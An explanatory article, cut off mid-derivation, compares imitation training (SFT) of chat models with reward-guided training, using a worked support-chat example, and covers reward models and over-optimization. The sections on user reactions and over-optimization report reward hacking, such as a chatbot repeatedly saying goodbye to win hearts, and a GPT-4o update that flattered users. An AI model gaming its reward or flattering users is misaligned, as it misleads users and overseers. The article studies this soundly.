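# Training chat models on good and bad replies with a reward, compared with imitating human replies

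## How a chat model learns from human replies

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further so that it answers people instead of continuing whatever text they type. Developers mostly use two kinds of further training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example replies, called demonstrations, and train the model to make those replies more probable. In reward-guided training, a person, a second model or an automatic check scores a reply, and the score determines whether training makes that reply more or less probable, and by how much. Reward-guided training comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. Most current chat models go through both kinds of training. Researchers still disagree about how much of the difference between the two methods comes from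 the reward itself.

### From scores to replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, put the vocabulary of GPT-type models at around 50,000. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

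$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z(s,a')}}$$

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is a candidate for the next token and *z* is its logit. π is the policy, the RL term for a model viewed as a probability distribution over its possible next actions. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Adding 0.7 to a single logit roughly doubles that token's probability relative to each of the others.

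To produce a reply, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product over its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.12. The rest of the probability lies on other replies, many of which may be good.

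### Where imitation sits in the training sequence

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary text, but that alone does not produce an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from early work with GPT. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, but it does not answer the request.

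In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) divides the training of a current model into three stages. Pre-training on large amounts of web text produces the base model. Mid-training continues with the best web text and written-out reasoning. It overlaps so much with SFT that Lambert lists the two as a single second stage, followed by RL.

OpenAI was already using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning (RL) in March 2022, when it trained InstructGPT on human demonstrations, then trained a reward model (a second model that predicts human judgements) and ran RL against it. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that SFT doesn't have to come first. It trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, although it trained the full R1 model by alternating two rounds of SFT with two of RL.

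Training effort has since shifted heavily toward RL. By Lambert's figures, RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026. GPU-hours somewhat overstate RL's share of the effort, because much of that time is spent sampling replies. In a pipeline like this, SFT mostly prepares the model for RL, so a comparison of "SFT" with "RL" usually compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL, and measures what RL adds.

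The term "human replies" is also now used loosely for the replies that models imitate. Jurafsky and Martin describe having people write both the prompts and the replies. For the Aya collection, 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 examples in 65 languages. Because this is slow and expensive, developers more often convert existing datasets with templates, and increasingly they have language models write the examples. SFT works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the reply, as long as it comes from outside the model being trained.

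### What one demonstration changes

The SFT loss for a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, averaged over the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The loss is about 0.1 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.9, and about 1.2 for one it gave 0.3. Pre-training uses the same loss. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists what developers change for fine-tuning. They wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking, take smaller training steps, and mask the user's words in the loss so that the model learns to write answers, not questions.

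What does the loss do to the logits? *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) gives the derivative for any token *a′* when the demonstration contains token *a*:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z(s, a')} = \pi(a' \mid s) - \mathbb{1}[a' = a]$$

The last term is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit against its derivative, so the demonstrated token's logit rises by the step size times one minus its current probability, and every other logit falls by the step size times its own token's current probability.

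A small example makes this concrete, and it will serve for the other training methods too. A customer contacts a shop's support chat and mentions not having an account number. Suppose the model has only three possible replies, and treat each of them as if it were a single token:

- A asks for the customer's name and email address instead, which is a good reply. The model gives it 0.30.
- B asks for the account number again. This is the bad reply, and the model gives it 0.60.
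- C is irrelevant, and gets 0.10.

These probabilities are invented, but trained models do make this mistake. Sodhi and colleagues trained small models on customer-service conversations and reported a case in which the imitation-trained model asked for an account ID that the customer had just said they didn't have.

Now a human agent's demonstration of A arrives, and the model takes one SFT step of size 1.

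| Reply | Before | Change in logit | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for name and email | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.59 |
| B: asks for account number again | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.32 |
| C: irrelevant | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

A second identical step would take A to about 0.74. This gain is smaller because A's probability had already risen, so its logit goes up by only 0.41. Updates shrink as the model comes to match the demonstration. *SRFT* (2025) describes the same arithmetic across a full vocabulary, where one token goes up and all the others go down in proportion to how probable they were, so the changes are broad and rather coarse.

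Real training differs from the table because it changes the logits indirectly, by changing the network's parameters. Every conversation uses the same parameters, so a training step on this customer's conversation also shifts the replies in other conversations.

### What imitation does well

The push on a demonstrated reply is one minus its probability, so it is strongest where the model is least likely to produce the reply. Suppose A had started at 0.001 instead of 0.30. A method that learns only from the model's own samples would need a thousand of them, on average, to get A once, while SFT raises A's logit by 0.999 at the first step. Zhao and colleagues note that training on outside replies can expose a model to behaviour that it would not yet reliably generate. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a practical case in which the company wanted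 an assistant that knew its internal documents. No pre-trained model had seen those documents, so no amount of sampling and scoring would have produced the facts in them.

Imitation is also stable. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* attributes this to the loss being convex in the logits, which means that reducing the loss step by step leads towards a good solution instead of getting stuck in a poor one. The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly over small changes, which is an idealisation, but the measurements agree with it. During SFT, the gradients shrank as training went on. Under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL method, the gradients from replies with below-average scores grew until the method's built-in limit cut them off.

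Imitation takes less compute than RL at first, but its returns diminish. In experiments by Sodhi and colleagues, imitating only the best-scoring replies took 0.48 hours per pass over the data, while PPO took 1.95 because it has to generate and score new replies during training. Imitation also provides a target for every token, whereas RL often provides a single score for an entire reply. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on solutions written by a stronger model, and 400,000 prompts brought it to 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% the same way would take about two million prompts and a similar amount of compute to the RL run it used for comparison. These results are for mathematics, where there may be more left to learn than in everyday chat.

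### The case from LIMA

The best-known argument that imitation might be enough for chat is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 demonstrations without any reward. The team selected 750 of these from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They wrote most of the other 250 themselves, keeping the answers in one consistent tone. Across 300 prompts, crowd workers rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%.

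The DaVinci003 result is interesting because OpenAI had trained that model with human feedback. Zhou and colleagues had collected their 1,000 examples to test what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They took results like this one as strong support for the hypothesis. A further experiment on conversation also supports it. The 1,000 examples included no dialogues, yet the model could hold a coherent one, and adding 30 hand-written dialogues greatly improved its conversation.

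This result proves less about imitation versus reward than the headline suggests. The percentages include ties, so raters strictly preferred GPT-4's reply in 57% of cases. More importantly, DaVinci003 grew out of a different base model and different data. The study did not include a version of the 65-billion-parameter model with further reward-guided training, so it could not measure what a reward would have added. Later experiments with matched data address that question directly. A less flattering reading of the hypothesis is that a thousand demonstrations teach mostly style. Thinking Machines, citing earlier work by Gudibande and colleagues, warn that a model which imitates a stronger one can pick up its style and confidence without its factual accuracy. If that happened here, raters comparing two fluent answers may not have noticed the factual errors.

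According to the RLHF Book, sets of around 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. The book puts the number of prompts needed to prepare a model for the later stages of training at around a million. It also notes that small, focused sets can still do well in narrow areas such as chat.

### Where imitation falls short

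The first problem is wording. Sodhi and colleagues point out that people express one meaning in many ways. An agent may tell a customer that the New York to Boston flight is confirmed, or that the JFK to BOS flight is booked. SFT rewards matching the exact words of the human reply. If reply A in the earlier support chat is split into two wordings, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.10, and the human wrote the rarer one, a single SFT step lowers the logit of the other wording by 0.20 and that of the irrelevant reply C by only 0.10. The good paraphrase is lowered more because it was more probable. The example overstates the damage, because the two wordings share parameters in a real network and raising one tends to raise the other.

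Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the same thing formally in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. They note that SFT is equivalent to a form of RL in which the model samples replies and is rewarded only for an exact copy of the demonstration. The reward for that copy is one divided by its probability. Any other reply earns zero, whether it is a paraphrase or nonsense.

Another weakness is that during SFT the model predicts each token after a prefix that somebody else wrote, which older papers call teacher forcing, but in use it continues from its own words. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes a cascade in which a small error puts the model in a context unlike its training data, where the next error is more likely and the model hasn't been trained to recover. Thinking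 Machines compare it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves in positions that a beginner will rarely reach. In the support chat, the model might ask for the account number again and annoy the customer. If the human agents seldom made that mistake, their conversations contain few examples of how to apologise and recover.

Researchers have long disagreed about how much harm exposure bias does. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, a 200-token reply has about an 87% chance of containing at least one, but a mistake is serious only if the model fails to recover from it. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether exposure bias was a serious problem, and noted that teacher forcing had remained the dominant way to train language models despite the criticism. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treated text generation as a case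 of imitation learning, the field that studies how programs copy an expert's actions. It used that field's bound on how errors accumulate, and found that models trained by teacher forcing do accumulate them.

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) provides good, more recent evidence of the mismatch. It took a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned from a larger model's reasoning and compared its next-token predictions after the larger model's text with those after its own. The predictions diverged, and the small model was much less confident than its teacher on the teacher's text. The paper's claim that errors then accumulate rapidly is an inference, and it concerns long chains of reasoning. Errors have much less room to accumulate in a two-sentence support reply.

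Human replies don't show the model which other replies are bad. In the table, B, which asks for the account number twice, fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but it would have fallen by exactly as much if it had been an excellent reply that the human agent didn't choose. Demonstrations can partly make up for this by showing the right behaviour in risky situations. LIMA's 1,000 examples included 13 replies that refused all or part of a harmful request, and the trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse where the harmful intent was only implied.

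Throwing out weak demonstrations does not solve the problem either. Sodhi and colleagues tried a version of SFT in which the model generated replies and was then trained to imitate only those that scored well. They observe that this raises the probability of good tokens without necessarily lowering that of bad ones, because it discards the low-scoring replies that could have been used to lower it. In their printed example, the filtered model also asked for the missing account ID. A single conversation can only illustrate the point, but this one is consistent with the arithmetic.

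### Two differences that comparisons mix

When an RL-trained model beats an SFT-trained one, their training has usually differed in two ways. The RL model learned from replies it sampled itself (on-policy training), while the SFT model learned from replies produced elsewhere (off-policy training). The RL model also learned from both good and bad replies. Zhao and colleagues organize their survey to separate these differences, considering first where a reply came from and then what kind of signal was attached to it.

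Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, filled in all four combinations.

| | Good replies only | Good and bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from outside | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own replies | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |

SimPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, making the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one. In 1–0 Reinforce, the model samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, which amounts to SFT. GRPO raises the probability of sampled answers that score above the average for their question and lowers the probability of those that score below it.

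Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions with each method and measured how much of its other abilities it lost. The two methods that train on the model's own replies, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, behaved much alike, as did SimPO and SFT, which train on replies from another source. Learning from its own replies protected the model from forgetting, and including bad replies made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that the model was already fairly likely to produce the replies it sampled, so training on them changes it less than training on replies from another source.

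They also found that the SFT loss does not in itself cause the forgetting. In a toy task with images of digits, they worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. A model trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with RL.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another version of the RLHF Book, attributes the difference in "generalization performance" in the four-way test entirely to the source of the data. This claim is broader than the experiment, which measured accuracy on one science task against scores on unrelated benchmarks. A support model could keep all its earlier abilities and still make mistakes in conversation, such as asking for the account number twice.

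It matters when the model's own replies are sampled. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also identifies on-policy data as the main reason RL causes less forgetting. But in its experiments, SFT caused severe forgetting when the replies were sampled once, from the model before training. SFT caused less forgetting when it used replies saved throughout an RL run, which came from the model as it changed.

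## How judgements of replies become a reward

A demonstration gives one example of a good reply and leaves all others unjudged. Reward-guided training needs a score for any reply the model produces, including those no human agent wrote. In the support-chat example, reply A, which asks for the customer's name and email address, has to score higher than reply B, which asks for the account number again. Developers get these judgements from people, users' reactions and machines. Each source has its own errors, which training can pass on to the model.

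### People comparing replies

In the standard method, a paid rater reads a conversation with two candidate replies and picks the better one. Many interfaces offer five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no middle option, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it reduced the answers to a choice between the two replies before training on them.

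The book describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a small one. Developers also keep buying new comparisons, because comparisons work best when the replies come from the current model or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

The price of a judgement depends on who makes it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, paid 87 online participants $14 an hour for half-hour sessions and collected about 1,000 comparisons, at roughly 60 cents per comparison. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used practising lawyers and valued their time at about $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or nearly $16 per judgement.

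Yang and colleagues tested whether comparing answers works better than grading them one at a time. For 30 legal tasks, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers compared pairs of answers and also graded single answers against a checklist. Rankings built from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for the checklists, and comparing took less than half the time. The advantage was smaller for individual judgements, where the answer meant to be better won 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% with checklists. The team set the intended order through its prompts, so it may not match every lawyer's idea of quality.

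Human raters have known biases. They tend to favour long answers, certain formatting and replies that agree with them, and the opening of a reply can sway them too much. The chosen reply may also be wrong, because the rater only had to prefer it to the alternative.

### Reactions from users

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed a chat tool for software developers for nine weeks and found ratings on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

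Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on an even rarer reaction, the heart that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict which replies would get one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model with a reward that combined helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the share of replies that got one by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28%, from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies.

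Helpfulness scores, however, fell by 4% with the small weight and by 16% with the larger one. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. OpenAI had a related problem with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, which it withdrew in April 2025.

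The user's next message can contain more information. A customer who gets reply B may well write "I just told you I don't have one", which gives a verdict and a reason. These messages are free, but somebody has to find the feedback in them, usually with another language model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of such feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

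Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of testing it is flawed. They had models revise bad replies with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the complaint raised a small model's rate of fixing the problem from 26% to 53%, and a larger model's from 70% to 89%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked an AI judge to compare the two revisions. The judge preferred the revision that fixed the problem in only 54% of the small model's cases and 34% of the larger model's.

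The figures from real conversations are not very reliable, because another AI judged whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed only weakly with a human checker (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is stronger for replies the team had deliberately broken, where kappa was 0.81. For those replies, the complaint raised the small model's rate of fixing the problem from 42.7% to 77.9%.

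A complaint may also reflect only one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the recipe was bad. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered feedback to keep only what would apply to anyone asking the same question, 47.9% passed. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions.

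Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, replace the user with a language model. They compute the probability the model gives to pleased next messages, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and displeased ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." The reward is the average log-probability of the pleased messages minus that of the displeased ones. It matched strong reward models on a range of benchmarks without new human labels. But the judgement comes from a model's predictions of what users would say, so it may miss the unexpected reactions that make real users' responses valuable.

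### Judgements made by machines

More often, developers ask a language model which of two replies is better, or have it score one reply against a list of criteria. This is far cheaper than asking people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) puts the cost at 8.3 cents for a human label and about 0.1 cent for one from GPT-5.2. Those labels were for spotting hate speech in TikTok comments, which is quicker than comparing two chat replies, so the cost ratio is only a rough guide.

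AI judges differ from people in consistent ways, so collecting more of their judgements doesn't average out the errors. *DSArena* (2026) compared three AI judges with human users on 500 pairs of data analyses. The users more often chose visually rich reports, while the AI judges gave more credit for heavy tool use and formal statistical checks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI judges were much more likely than the user to choose replies that used details remembered about the user. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found signs that superficial features, such as length and the year of a cited work, can also sway AI judges.

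If a developer already has human replies, a program can score a new reply by its similarity to the human one. Sodhi and colleagues, for instance, rewarded replies whose similarity passed a threshold. This costs very little and can reward a paraphrase, which SFT does not. But it undervalues a good reply with different content. If the human agent asked for a name and email address, an offer to find the order by phone number might score poorly.

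A program can judge some qualities without anyone's opinion, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a reply avoids the letter u as instructed. Such a check takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it covers only what somebody managed to program. A poem can start every sentence with g, as requested, and still be bad. Mathematical answers can also be hard to check, because programs often fail to extract the final answer from a reply. For this reason, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked every mathematics item by hand in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models. In the support chat, a rule against the words "account number" would catch reply B, but it would also penalise "You don't need your account number."

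### From comparisons to a number

Raters can compare only a tiny fraction of the replies that a model might give. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces one number, *r*, for a prompt and reply. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

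$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B for prompt *x*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula is the same softmax that a language model uses to choose its next token, but with only two options.

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a reward of 1.2 and reply B a reward of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

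The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose reply A's reward is 1 higher than reply B's, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If training could adjust the two rewards directly, a step of size 1 would raise A's reward by 0.27 and lower B's by 0.27, increasing the prediction for A to 82%. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and each reward would move by 0.73 in the other direction because the prediction was further off. When 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, these changes cancel out at a difference of about 1. Training therefore gives two replies closer rewards when raters are more evenly split between them.

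Adding 10 to the rewards of both replies changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so comparisons can't determine a zero point. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because raters never compare a reply to one customer with a reply to another. A reward of 3 in one conversation and 2 in another therefore doesn't show that the first reply was better. To compare several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first had to shift each one so that the starting policy's average reward was zero.

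Pairs also remove influences that single labels leave in. A customer whose parcel is lost may click thumbs down on a good reply. When two replies to the same message are compared, the lost parcel affects both ratings and cancels out. Han and colleagues had no such control, and the hearts in their data clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot. A pair can also rank two replies that would both have earned a thumbs up, but it doesn't record whether either reply was good.

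A single number per reply cannot represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it merges groups of raters with opposite tastes into one average. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that when each chatbot has a single score, the Bradley-Terry rule mispredicts votes between closely related chatbots. The votes came from Arena, a public site where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. The paper suggests, but does not test, that reward models may have a similar problem, since two replies sampled from one model are often near-copies.

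### How often people and reward models agree

People often disagree about which reply is better, which limits how accurate a reward model can look. Some teams therefore ask several raters and keep the majority's choice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts compare each of more than 5,000 pairs of research reports. They kept pairs in which both reports were good, because a scoring system learns less from an obvious choice. Raters probably also disagree more about such close pairs.

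People also don't always repeat their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one reply much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better. Experts can agree with each other much more than lay raters do. For replies offering emotional support, *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports agreement of 0.08 to 0.27 among lay raters and 0.40 to 0.80 among experts. The two groups' scores come from slightly different statistics, but 1 means perfect agreement on both.

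Reward models do best where there is a right answer. *DualEval* (2026) tested two on human votes that had a clear winner. The proprietary one did better, picking the winner in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 72% to 74% of pairs in other areas. The public one ranged from 57% to 71%. The accuracy of AI judges varies just as much. On 400 pairs of replies for dementia care, the judge in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) matched the human majority 81.3% of the time.

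A reward model that scores highly on a benchmark may still be poor at predicting what a particular user wants. One of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models had the highest average score in *RewardBench 2*, 84.1, on a test that mostly involves picking the one correct reply out of four. Models from the same family averaged only 58.8% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where participants judged replies to their own questions. A small model trained on such participants' judgements reached 72.8% on people who weren't in its training data. This is close to how often people repeated their own strong preferences (74%), although both figures come from small samples.

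### When a higher reward means a worse reply

A reward model that is right three times out of four can be a useful guide to ordinary replies. But training pushes the policy towards the replies that score highest, and many of those score high because the reward model overrates them. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. The goodbyes from Meta's chatbot are a mild case.

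Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized replies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n*, which samples *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They checked the results with the gold model.

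They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which grows as a policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 0.6 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

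Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly they fade, and each method has its own values. Under best-of-*n*, real quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this curve using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the later results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

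Random error explains only part of the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Picking replies with high scores then favours quality and lucky errors equally, so half of any rise in the score is a real improvement in quality. True quality would therefore keep rising, though more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must come from errors that don't fit these assumptions or from some other cause. For example, the proxy may consistently overrate some feature, as Meta's reward model did with "bye".

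Gao and colleagues found no equally neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If the true quality of replies follows a bell curve, the best of *n* random replies lies about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the average, and choosing it uses a KL divergence *K* of about log *n*. The gain in quality therefore grows with the square root of *K*. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* different replies, so even perfect use of the data can't find anything better than the best of those. Optimizing beyond what the data supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimization. Since this limit on *K* grows with the logarithm of *M*, ten times as many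 comparisons justify raising *K* by only about 2.3.

To test the rule, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. They sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-*n* reached with each proxy. √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak for the 0.6-billion proxies, 98.9% for the 1.7-billion ones and 97.2% for the 4-billion ones. √log *M* grows by only about 40% as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold over this range.

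The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. For the smallest proxies, plain log *M* fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better after the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels. The tests on the two larger sizes favoured the square root. The team again used a reward model in place of human judges, and optimized only by selecting or reweighting replies it had already sampled, without training a policy on the rewards.

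## Updating a model on scored replies

Suppose the support-chat model has answered the same customer many times, giving reply A 30% of the time, B 60% and C 10%. A reward model gives +1 to A, which asks for a name and email address, and −1 to the other two. Developers can train on these scored replies in several ways, which differ most in how they use the bad ones.

### Keeping only the best replies

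The simplest method, called filtered SFT or rejection sampling, keeps the replies whose reward passes a threshold and runs SFT on them. Out of 100 sampled replies, it keeps about 30, all copies of A. Each one changes the logits exactly as a human demonstration of A would. The other 70 have no effect, so B becomes less likely only because A becomes more likely.

Fine-tuning only on replies that score above a threshold adds just one round of sampling and scoring to ordinary SFT. But prompts that the model usually answers badly yield few examples, so the training data favors what the model already does well. A reply that barely passes the threshold also counts as much as the best one.

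### Labelling replies with their scores

Return conditioning keeps every reply and adds its score to the input. Sodhi and colleagues tested a version called a Decision Transformer. They sorted the scores into bins, gave each bin its own token, and ran SFT on all the replies with the matching token in the input. In use, the developer always supplies the token for the top bin. Lu and colleagues also sorted rewards into bins in their method, Quark, which they applied to qualities such as toxicity.

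If good replies get one label and bad replies another, a perfectly trained support model would always give A under the good label. Under the bad label, it would give B 86% of the time and C 14%. The bad replies therefore train the model to give bad replies when it sees the bad label. They can improve its good replies only indirectly, through the parameters both labels share. Sodhi and colleagues expect training with labels to beat filtering only when the replies that filtering discards contain something the model doesn't already know.

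Return conditioning also needs data that contains complete replies with high scores, and the number of replies needed to find them can grow exponentially with length. It can't join the good opening of one reply to the good ending of another. Sodhi and colleagues suspect this matters little in dialogue, because two replies that have diverged never reach the same text again and so have no point at which to join them.

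### Steering with a value for each token

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, leave the SFT model as it is and train a second network to judge its next token. Their method, ILQL, learns two quantities. *Q* estimates the eventual reward if a particular token comes next, and *V* estimates it for the text so far. Leaving out a small extra term that lowers *Q* for tokens rarely seen in the data, the loss at each token is

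$$\big(R + V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 + \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2$$

where *R* is any reward given at that token and *s′* is the text after adding it. The left part makes *Q* match the value of the text that the token leads to. The setting τ determines how optimistic *V* is. At τ = 0.5, *V* is the average outcome, which is −0.4 in the support chat. At τ = 0.9 it rises to 0.59, closer to the best reply in the data.

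The optimism matters when a good reply starts like many bad ones. Snell and colleagues give the example of writing positive film reviews. Most reviews that open with "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most positive ones can open that way too. A method that learns average outcomes avoids that opening, while ILQL can learn that an excellent continuation exists.

To write a reply, the system multiplies each token's original probability by a factor that depends on its value:

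$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\eta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}$$

If *Q* equals the rewards in the support chat and the multiplier η is 1, A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.76, while B's falls from 0.60 to 0.21 and C's from 0.10 to 0.03. Bad replies lower *Q* for the tokens that lead to them. Sodhi and colleagues found it more effective to use the same values to rank finished replies.

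For ILQL, Snell and colleagues trained three networks (the SFT model, the value model and a slowly updated copy of the value model) and needed two of them to generate text. Training took about twice as long as SFT, but the results were fairly stable. On a dialogue task where ILQL also scored highest, its score had a standard deviation of 0.46 across training settings, compared with 0.72 for filtered SFT and 1.15 for a Decision Transformer. The standard deviation rose to 2.82 when the team used the values to weight the training of a new policy instead of steering the old one.

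### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the model itself, using the good and the bad replies. They aim to maximize the expected reward, which is each reply's reward weighted by its probability:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

In the support chat, *J* is 0.30 − 0.60 − 0.10 = −0.4. To raise it, training needs its gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ. The rewards don't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

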